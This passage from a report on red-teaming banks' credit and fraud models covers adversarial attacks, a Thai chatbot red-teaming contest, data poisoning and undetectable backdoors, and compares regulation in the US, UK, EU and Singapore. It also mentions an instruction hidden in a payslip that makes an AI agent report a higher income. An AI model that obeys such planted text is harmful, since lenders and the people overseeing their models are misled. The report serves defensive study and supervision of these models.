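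Lowering the limit on automatic approvals may have been an easier repair than retraining the model, though the paper doesn't test it. In the successful searches, the overdraft rose to the highest amount that the system would authorise, so a lower limit would have reduced the loss from every one of these attacks, including any that the retrained model still misses.

### Thailand's banking contest

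Thailand held its first national AI red-teaming event in mid-2026, at the end of a week of meetings on AI governance. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), a government body, organised it with the national cybersecurity agency, a state technology centre and the banking industry's security-response team. According to bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai news site, the organisers started with finance because banks were rapidly adopting language models for customer service and internal work.

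The main event was a contest with two tracks. In one, contestants talked to a fictional bank's chatbot as ordinary customers would and tried to make it behave unethically or unsafely. In the other, they looked for technical weaknesses that would make the system reveal secrets. The organisers wanted to train red-teamers and develop a model for a Thai standard on assessing AI risks. The report on the event gives no success rates.

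Neither track involved a credit or fraud model. A chatbot that reveals secrets could still help someone attack such a model, for example by disclosing which features the bank uses or the amount above which staff check a payment. This would give the attacker grey-box instead of black-box knowledge.

### Live testing in the UK

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs AI Live Testing, a programme for firms that want to deploy AI. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each and intended to start work with the first in October 2025. The programme aims to give firms the confidence to use AI and to help the FCA understand the risks, which are broader aims than that of a red-team exercise.

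The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October 2026, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from this programme. They cover governance, operational resilience and the treatment of customers, according to a law firm's summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) reports the regulator's concern about dependence on outside suppliers. Such dependence also limits white-box testing, as noted earlier.

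Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings it has detected in the use of AI at more than 200 firms. That figure covers the use of AI in general, so it doesn't show how many risk models an attacker could fool.

### Why there are so few results

Cartella and colleagues' live trial of a working fraud detector is the closest match to the Luxembourg study. The researchers at the Politecnico di Milano used real bank transfers but built the detectors themselves. *PermuteAttack* (2020) proposed using simulated attacks to validate retail credit scores, but it did not report on a bank's system. Across all industries, Dyrmishi and colleagues found only 53 studies that introduced or applied such attacks on models for data in rows and columns.

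Banks have good reason to keep weaknesses secret, because criminals can exploit a published one until it is fixed. The Luxembourg team had signed a confidentiality agreement and could not name the features they attacked. They released their software with public Lending Club loan data instead of the bank's data, so others can check the method but not the result at the bank.

Secrecy probably also makes published results look better than results overall, because a bank is more likely to let researchers publish a weakness it has repaired than one it can't repair. One successful repair in Luxembourg is therefore poor evidence about how often repairs succeed.

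### Attacks that nobody tried

The zeros in the table above would have suggested that the model was safe if the Luxembourg team had not then written a new attack. The repaired model's clean result is similarly limited, because it covers only CoEvA2. A later attack, MoEvA2, succeeded up to 100 percent of the time in some applications, according to TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022). It might not beat the repaired model, since an early version brought only limited improvement in the Luxembourg team's own trials. The 2020 paper does not report trying it on the repaired model.

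A bank can estimate how many weaknesses its testers have missed, though not what they are, by having two red teams test the same model separately. Suppose the first team finds ten weaknesses and the second finds eight, including four of the first team's ten. The second team found 40 percent of what the first team found. If it also found 40 percent of all the weaknesses, there are 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total. The teams have found 14 different ones between them, so about six remain.

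The overlap between two red teams' findings gives an estimate of the total number of weaknesses, a method ecologists use to count animals. The estimate is too low if some weaknesses are easier to find than others, because both teams will find the easy ones. It is still useful as a warning, because if two teams each find several weaknesses and none match, there are probably many more.

### Results that go out of date

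A bank that retrains its model may undo a repair or create a new weakness. If each monthly retraining had a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance of it happening at least once in a year would be 46 percent (1 − 0.95¹²).

Rerunning stored attacks is quick, but they were designed to beat the old model, so the new model might reject all of them and still approve slightly different ones. The Luxembourg bank could also have run a small new search each month. At nine minutes per request, a search on 200 requests takes about 30 hours on the same computer. If the attack worked on 2 percent of requests, the chance of finding nothing in 200 would be 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 percent.

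The bank also has to keep the 4,000 attack records in its training data, because a developer who later rebuilds the model from only genuine requests would undo the repair, perhaps without knowing it.

Retraining a model less often also makes red-team results last longer. Melo et al. (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, argue that a fraud detector that withstands attacks can avoid the expense of frequent retraining. But even with adversarial training, the detector still has to keep up with changes in honest customers' habits.

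### Models tuned to the test

Developers who know which attack the red team will use can train the model to resist that attack and little else, even if they don't intend to cheat. In Luxembourg, the same algorithm, CoEvA2, produced the training examples and carried out the retest. The retest used new requests, which shows that the model had not simply memorised the old ones, but it could still have learned to recognise a pattern specific to CoEvA2. For example, CoEvA2 tends to push the overdraft to the maximum, so a model could defeat it by rejecting very large overdrafts and remain open to an attacker who asks for half as much.

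The red team can keep some of its attacks secret to check whether a repair also works against attacks the developers haven't seen. Suppose it has ten methods, each with a success rate of 12 percent. It gives the developers the results of seven and holds back three. If the repair cuts the success rate to 1 percent on the seven but only to 9 percent on the other three, most of the improvement is limited to the attacks the developers saw.

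Each attack can serve this purpose only once, because the developers will want to see why it worked. A bank that repairs its model several times therefore needs a steady supply of new attacks, and inventing them is one of the better uses for AI agents.

### Backdoors that testers cannot find

Black-box testers can't rule out a well-made backdoor, however many attempts they make. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide one from every practical test. A bank has to rely instead on control over how the model was trained and where the data came from. The Luxembourg bank had fairly good control because its own staff had built the model from its own records.

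A red team can test those controls even though it can't rule out a backdoor in the model. With permission, a tester could try to slip 50 records that share a trigger into a copy of the training data, as a dishonest employee or data supplier would. If the bank's checks catch the records in 9 of 10 trials, the bank knows roughly how hard it would be to plant a crude backdoor. It learns little about what a vendor that controls the whole training process could do.

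### From a copy to the full system

An attack that beats a copy of the model may fail against the whole system, which can include identity checks, limits on amounts and human reviewers. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that a stated income that doesn't fit the applicant's job or expenses could look suspicious in a manual or automated inspection, even if the model accepts it.

How much protection human reviewers provide depends on which cases they read. Suppose 12 percent of attacks beat the copy, and reviewers recognise 60 percent of the false applications they read. If they read every approved application, the success rate against the full system is 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 percent. If they read only a quarter, it is 12 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.6) = 10.2 percent. In Luxembourg, employees read only the requests that the model rejected. A successful attack produced an approval, so no reviewer would have seen it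 before the money left the bank.

Testing on a copy of the detector can also make an attack look easier than it is, because testers directly edit features that a real attacker could change only indirectly. Melo et al. address this in adversarial training by altering the raw fields and updating the detector's summaries of past payments to match. A red team can do the same if it has the software that computes the features.

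Testing everything through the real application process would be more realistic but expensive. Simonetto and colleagues cite earlier research on malware, network traffic and text suggesting that attacks on the features can be a good, much cheaper substitute if they obey the rules of the domain. Nobody has shown this for loans or payments. A sensible compromise is to make thousands of attempts on the copy and then send a few dozen of the successful ones through the live system, as Cartella and colleagues did on a small scale.

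### Assurance or display

Some researchers doubt that red-team exercises provide much assurance. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined exercises in the AI industry and the research literature. They found that the exercises often had a vague purpose and differed in what was tested, who tested it, what resources the testers had and what happened afterwards. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", a display that makes people feel safer without protecting them. But they accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, and they offer a list of questions for planning and reporting an exercise.

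Their criticism concerns systems that generate text and images, where it can be hard to agree on what counts as a failure. Failure is easier to define for a risk model, because a loan that the lender should have refused is a definite error with a cost. The other criticisms apply equally to finance. The table compares the two exercises on the points that Feffer and colleagues raise.

| | Luxembourg bank | Thai contest |
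|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find ways to obtain overdrafts that the bank should refuse | Train testers, gather knowledge and prepare a standard |
| System tested | A model in use | The chatbot of an imaginary bank |
| Testers | University researchers and bank staff | Contestants |
| Published results | Success rates before and after the repair | None in the report on the event |
| What followed | A retrained model, on trial beside the original | Planned use in a national standard |

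The Thai contest was partly a public display, but its organisers presented it as a way to build skills, and it may well have done that. It would be security theatre for a bank to cite the contest as evidence that its own credit model was safe.

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), who work on Microsoft's red team, make a more modest case for red-teaming. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* argues that securing an AI system is never finished, and that the aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth. The team has an obvious interest in defending its own work, but this aim suits finance well because both the cost and the gain are in money. It also gives a bank a claim it can test, unlike "the model is secure", which is too vague to check. For example, testers could refute "an attacker would spend more than $10,000 for each $10,000 loan" by finding one cheap,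 repeatable attack.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating successful and failed attacks as equally informative. A valid attack that works proves that the weakness exists, even if the testers had a vague brief or an interest in the outcome. A failed attack shows only that those methods didn't work with that access and that much effort. Banks therefore have a stronger case for using red-teaming to find faults than to certify that there are none.

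### Whether testing reduces losses

Banks pay for red-team exercises in the hope of losing less money later, but no published study appears to have measured whether the exercises reduce losses. The Luxembourg paper reports a lower attack success rate after the repair but not whether unpaid overdrafts changed. Cartella and colleagues counted the altered frauds that went undetected but did not track the company's losses after a repair.

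Comparing banks that test their models with banks that don't would be misleading, because those that test may be more careful in other ways. Comparing one bank's losses before and after an exercise would also be misleading, because fraud rises and falls for many other reasons. Random assignment would deal with both problems. For instance, an industry body could offer exercises to 50 banks, choose 25 at random to go first, and use the other 25 as a comparison group until they have theirs a year later.

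A study of whether red-team testing reduces successful attacks may need at least about fifty banks, half of them tested, observed for a year. Suppose each untested bank suffers two successful attacks on its model a year, and testing halves that number. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the study would need about 49 successful attacks in the untested group, or roughly what 25 banks would suffer in a year. This assumes that attacks are independent, but one fraud ring may be behind many of them, and the study would then need more banks or more time.

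Total losses from fraud and early default are a better outcome measure than the number of attacks banks notice, because they include attacks that nobody recognised. Counting only noticed attacks could make testing appear harmful, since a bank that has just seen a red team's methods may recognise more real attacks. The researchers should subtract the cost of the exercise and the profit lost on honest customers whom the repaired model refuses from any reduction in losses. They should also check whether criminals moved from the tested banks to the untested ones, which would raise losses in the comparison group and make testing look more effective than it is for the industry as a whole.

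Weaker evidence would be much easier to collect. A bank with ten models could compare each model's attack success rate before launch with its fraud losses a year later. If the models with the highest attack success rates did not have higher losses, after adjusting for the number and size of the payments they handle, the success rate is a poor guide to real danger.

The bank in Luxembourg records whether customers repay, so it could also have compared overdrafts that only its original model approved with those that both the original and repaired models approved. If, for example, 30 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second went unpaid, the repaired model would be identifying real losses, though some of these customers might be ordinary bad risks and not attackers. The paper mentions that a check of historical data "revealed remarkable results for the last year", but does not give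 figures or describe the results.

The FCA's *FS25/5* (2025) promises an evaluation of AI Live Testing in the first quarter of 2027. The programme was designed for 10 to 20 firms that applied to join, so the evaluation is unlikely to show whether testing reduced their losses, even if it reports them.

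## Who tests, how independent they are and what the rules require

Staff at the Luxembourg bank had built the overdraft model, and the bank's data-science team also helped attack it. This gave the researchers good access, but it would have worked badly if the staff had mainly wanted the model to pass.

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) says that a model's critics need an incentive to look for faults, the competence to find them and enough influence to get them fixed. The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises US national banks.

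### What independence protects against

Developers test for the problems they have thought of. If they assumed applicants state their incomes honestly, they will probably test the model on honest incomes too.

Moving testers to another department does little good if they think like the developers. Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses and its developers miss 30. A second team that also misses 30 percent, but for unrelated reasons, would miss only 9 of those 30. A team that shares the developers' training and assumptions might miss 15 of the 30 for the same reasons the developers did, plus about 30 percent of the other 15, leaving 19 or 20 undetected.

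Payment can also distort a test. Suppose a testing firm makes $100,000 a year in profit from a lender and expects to keep the work for five years. If a damning report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, it lowers the firm's expected profit by $200,000. Hiding a weakness costs the firm money only if somebody later traces a loss back to the test. If there is a 5 percent chance of a $1 million claim, the expected cost is $50,000.

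The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and other economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. A pollution reading is easier to recheck than a red-team exercise, so the same reforms might work less well for banks.

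The people who use a model are not reliable critics either. According to the 2011 guidance, they are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. For example, a sales team that earns a commission on each loan has little reason to object if the model approves too many.

Even an honest and competent report does little good if the bank can ignore it. The Federal Reserve and the OCC wanted validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings. They suggested judging a validator's influence by how often the bank had changed a model because of the validator's work. A board could judge its red team the same way, by counting how many serious findings led to a fix before launch.

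Pressure from outside the bank also matters. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of a bank, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

### Four possible testers

| Tester | Access | Expertise | Incentive |
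|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validation team | Code, data and developers, all year | Knows the model well, but may never have attacked one | The bank pays their salaries, and colleagues want the launch |
| Hired firm | Whatever the contract allows, for weeks or months | Practised attackers, who may know little about lending | Wants to be hired again |
| Peer bank | Very little, because of competition and privacy law | Faces the same fraud rings and runs similar models | Could exploit what it learns, or go easy on a bank that will test it next |
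| Public authority | Can demand documents and data | Sees many banks, but may employ few people who can attack a model | Does not need the bank's fees, but may not want to find fault with a model it has already accepted |

A bank should usually combine an internal team with a hired firm. The internal team can supply the feature software and reject impossible applications, while the firm brings attacks that the developers have not seen. The board's audit committee should hire the firm, because the lending department wants the model approved. A fixed multi-year contract would also help, since the bank could not end it early over one bad report.

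A peer bank is more useful as a source of attack methods than as a tester. It doesn't need access to another bank's model to describe how a fraud ring got past its own detector.

A public authority can improve other people's tests by rerunning a sample of them. In the example above, the firm gains a net $150,000 by hiding a weakness. If the authority reran one exercise in ten and always found what the firm had hidden, a penalty of more than $1.5 million would remove that gain. The authority would need its own skilled attackers, and it would have to guard the reports closely because a collection of weaknesses from many banks would be valuable to criminals.

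### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, known as SR 26-2. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts with suitable skills, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. However, the new text is looser than the old one on many practical points.

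| Point | 2011 guidance | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally people who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the result | The rigour of the review matters more than the bank's organisational structure |
| First validation | Before use, with exceptions such as a lack of data | Generally before use, with exceptions such as an urgent business need |
| Later reviews | At least once a year | Frequency varies with the model |
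| Serious faults | Forbid the model, or allow it only under very tight limits | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it |
| Unusual inputs | Try extreme values, and vary several inputs together | No mention |
| Program code | Only approved people can change it, and the bank logs every change | No mention |
| Deliberate attack | No mention | No mention |

The difference over independence is partly one of emphasis, because the 2011 guidance also treated independence as a means to honest review. It allowed developers to do some of the validation if an independent party examined their work.

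Neither SR 26-2 nor the older guidance discusses people who try to fool a model or corrupt its data. A bank could count a red-team exercise as effective challenge, but nothing in SR 26-2 would prompt it to run one. The older guidance's rule on program code would at least have made it harder for an employee to plant a backdoor.

The old tests of unusual inputs would have helped less than they seem to in the earlier credit example, where an applicant got under the lender's limit by waiting for one application to drop off her record and overstating her income by $7,000. Neither change was enough alone, so a validator who varied one input at a time would have missed the combination. Varying both together would have revealed it, but the validator might still have approved the model. The Federal Reserve and OCC told validators to look for unexpectedly large changes in the output, and here the score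 moved exactly as the formula predicts; the fault was that the lender trusted the stated income.

#### Use before validation

When a bank uses a model before validating it, SR 26-2 recommends telling the people affected about the model's limitations and adding controls such as closer monitoring or limits on use. The lender in the red-team example faced 1,000 attacks a year, 12 percent of which succeeded. If it launched the model three months before validation was complete, it could expect about 30 successful attacks in that time, costing $300,000 at $10,000 per loan. A temporary limit of $2,000 per loan would reduce the loss to $60,000 if the number of attacks stayed the same. A bank could use the same controls while it waits for a red team.

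#### Models from vendors

The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methodology. They still recommend that the bank validate the product, using its own staff or outsiders, and that it understand the model's design and development data. They do not explain how the bank should do this if the vendor refuses to share that information. In practice the bank has to negotiate access before it signs the contract. The agencies also recommend monitoring a vendor's model against real outcomes, but this could reveal a backdoor only after somebody had used it.

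#### No penalty for ignoring it

SR 26-2 is not binding. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they keep their power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner could therefore object because a fraud detector was losing the bank large sums, but not merely because the bank had not tested it.

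In the firmer 2011 text, the Federal Reserve and OCC told all banks to make their policies consistent with its principles and supervisory expectations. In April 2026, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

#### Generative and agentic AI

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because it is new and changing quickly. The guidance covers a neural network that scores loans, but not a chatbot. If an AI agent reads applicants' payslips and passes an income figure to a logistic regression, SR 26-2 covers the regression but not the agent. An attacker could hide an instruction in a payslip that makes the agent report a higher income. The agencies expect banks to cover tools outside the guidance through their own governance.

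Commentators disagree about whether this is a retreat. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers themselves must sort out many of the concerns about AI agents. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, in the same publication, is more favourable and argues that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework.

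### Other US documents

On 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) published a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the term that a recent executive order substituted for artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions and fraud detection, among other uses. The OCC suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can make payments could therefore rank as riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

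The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework. Under it, cybersecurity controls may extend to "data and model integrity", which could include protection against poisoning. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm, which matters because a backdoor hardly affects average performance. The independence of testing may depend on how important the use is.

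However, the framework creates no new expectations for banks, and the OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. Other models, such as ordinary credit-scoring models, fall mainly under SR 26-2, which does not mention attacks.

According to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), state agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. In June, federal regulators were still asking banks how they used AI and were not yet being prescriptive, according to unnamed sources cited in The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

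The US Treasury released a risk-management framework for AI in financial services in February 2026. It adapts a general framework that NIST published in 2023, which names data poisoning and adversarial examples as security concerns. In December 2025, NIST released a draft cybersecurity profile for AI, part of which covers protecting AI systems themselves. Banks can find more help with attacks in these three documents than in SR 26-2, but following them is voluntary.

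### The EU's duty for credit scoring

The EU has gone furthest in legally requiring AI systems to resist attack. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* lists data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks providers should guard against.

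Annex III of the Act classifies systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy as high-risk. The same entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and it covers models that score people, not those that score only companies. The Act's recitals also exclude models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. Among the models in this report, the duty therefore applies mainly to consumer credit scoring.

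As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply. The EU amended the Act in May 2026, and the rules for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time.

The delay was partly because technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. A lender that cut its attack success rate from 12 to 3 percent, for example, would still have no official way to tell whether 3 percent is "appropriate".

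The wording also leaves doubt about who counts as an attacker. Article 15(5), as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, covers "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. This clearly includes a hacker who changes training labels. It is less clear whether it includes a loan applicant who overstates her income, because the lender invited her to fill in the form. She is not authorised to lie, but a lender could argue that she exploited its failure to check her income rather than a vulnerability in the AI system. An employee who corrupts labels may not be a third party. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) identifies other legal difficulties in the article, and gaps between its terms and those that machine-learning researchers use.

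The EU AI Act requires little independence in testing. Under Article 43, the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. A lender that builds its own model could run the attacks itself, judge the results and declare the model compliant, although authorities can investigate later.

### The UK and Singapore

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. The five principles cover model identification, governance, development, independent validation, and ways to limit the damage from a poor model. They are firmer than SR 26-2 on independence because they make independent validation a principle of its own. They address error and misuse in general but do not require testing against an attacker.

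The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems, judge how much each one matters and apply controls throughout its life, including testing and monitoring. The authority's guidelines are not law, but it can take a firm's failure to follow them into account when it assesses the firm's risk. This can put pressure on banks to comply, which the US agencies chose not to do with their guidance.

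### Threat-led penetration tests

Some regulators already require banks to undergo simulated attacks, but on their computer systems rather than their risk models. Under CBEST, which the Bank of England started in 2014, a bank hires two accredited suppliers. One studies who might attack the bank, and the other imitates those attackers against its live systems while regulators oversee the work. TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's version, is similar.

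The EU has since made such tests compulsory for selected firms. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires these firms to run a threat-led test at least every three years, though authorities can change the interval. The test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions. The large banks that the ECB supervises directly must use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff, but need an outside team for every third test. DORA's rules on the independence of testers are more detailed than those in any of the documents on models.

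The Bank of England publishes summaries of what CBEST tests find, without naming the banks. They describe unpatched or badly configured systems, weak passwords, overly broad access rights, slow detection of intruders and staff whom testers could trick. An intruder with broad access rights may be able to reach fraud labels or copy a risk model. But the summaries don't cover the outputs that a credit or fraud model gives after a break-in.

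DORA does not exclude risk models that support a critical function, such as approving payments, from threat-led testing. Testers could try to change 20 fraud labels without anybody noticing, but nothing requires them to. A false statement on an ordinary application form involves no break-in, so a bank could pass every threat-led test and still lend to anyone who claims to earn $90,000.

### Who tests the supervisor

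SR 26-2 is guidance for banks, so it does not cover the models that the Federal Reserve uses to judge them. The Federal Reserve has a validation unit for its stress-test models, with staff who do not build them. In 2012 it also set up a council of outside academics to advise on validation. The unit's staff have access to the models and the expertise to review them, but they work for the Federal Reserve.

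The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the arrangement in 2016. It found that the Federal Reserve had focused on checking individual component models and had not managed the risks of the combined system in the same way. The Federal Reserve had also not measured how much uncertainty the combined models added to the final results.

Suppose each of the 21 component models is typically wrong by $5 billion. If the errors are unrelated, many of them cancel out, and the total is typically wrong by about $23 billion (5 × √21). If all 21 models share the same mistaken assumption, the errors add up to $105 billion. A validator who examined each model separately would see an error of $5 billion in both cases.

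In Europe, banks make their own projections for the stress test. The European Court of Auditors found in 2019 that the European Banking Authority had few staff for the test and relied on national supervisors to check the banks' figures. Those supervisors may not want their own country's banks to look weak.

The GAO and the Court of Auditors audited procedures. Neither tried to build a portfolio that would beat the test, and no published exercise appears to have done so for a large authority's test. The Federal Reserve now invites public comments every year, which will bring in more critics, but banks have little reason to report errors that favour them.

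Another central bank would be a better tester. Its staff know stress tests and have no capital requirement at stake, though they might soften their criticism to keep good relations. The law may not allow them access to the confidential loan data they would need.

The Federal Reserve could also pay outsiders for each error they find that understates losses. In the earlier example, a bank saved $75 million a year by moving into warehouse loans whose risk the formula underestimated. A $1 million reward might persuade an academic to look for such an error, though it would be too small to persuade that bank to report it.

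### Whether to make adversarial tests compulsory

A bank that isn't required to test will probably test too little, because some of the benefits go to others. Suppose a red-team exercise costs a bank $300,000, saves it $250,000 in fraud, and saves other lenders $150,000 because a fraud ring can't use the same method and the stolen money against them. The exercise is worth $400,000 in all, but the bank would lose $50,000 by paying for it. The gap between the bank's benefit and the total benefit is wider if the bank is so large that taxpayers might have to rescue it.

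Competition further discourages lenders from testing their models. A lender that repairs its model may ask more customers for payslips, and some of them will go to a rival that never tested. If tests were compulsory, the rival would also have a reason to ask for payslips. An authority could also compare the results across banks, whereas the few results available now come mostly from firms that chose to publish them.

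The main argument against requiring these tests is that nobody has shown they reduce losses. They would also cost small lenders more per loan. At $300,000 per test, a lender that makes a million loans a year pays 30 cents per loan, while one that makes 2,000 pays $150. Small lenders might give up their own models and buy from the same few vendors, so one successful attack would work against many of them.

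A legal duty to test could lower the quality of tests. Banks that want only a certificate would look for cheap, lenient testers, and a sudden rise in demand would bring in inexperienced ones. Rules that named particular attacks would encourage developers to tune their models to those attacks.

Delay also carries risks. According to the article that defended the regulators' silence on generative AI, SR 26-2 recognises the risk of *not* using models. A bank that waits six months for a red team may keep using an older detector that is easier to evade. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need (Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*). Examiners could use these tools to question a bank about attacks without a new rule.

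These objections are strong against a duty for every lender and every model, but much weaker for large banks whose models approve payments or loans without a human check. Many of those banks in the EU already have to run threat-led tests, and the ECB asks for at least three attack scenarios in each test. Authorities could require one scenario to target a risk model, including attacks through the ordinary application or payment channel. The bank would have to hire a specialist in such models, but it would already have the control team, the legal cover and the outside testers.

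Such a rule could require the board to record its response to each serious finding, with either a date for the repair or a reason for accepting the risk. It should not set a pass mark, because that would reward lenient testing. An authority could also randomly stagger when the rule takes effect, as in the trial proposed earlier, to find out whether it reduces losses.
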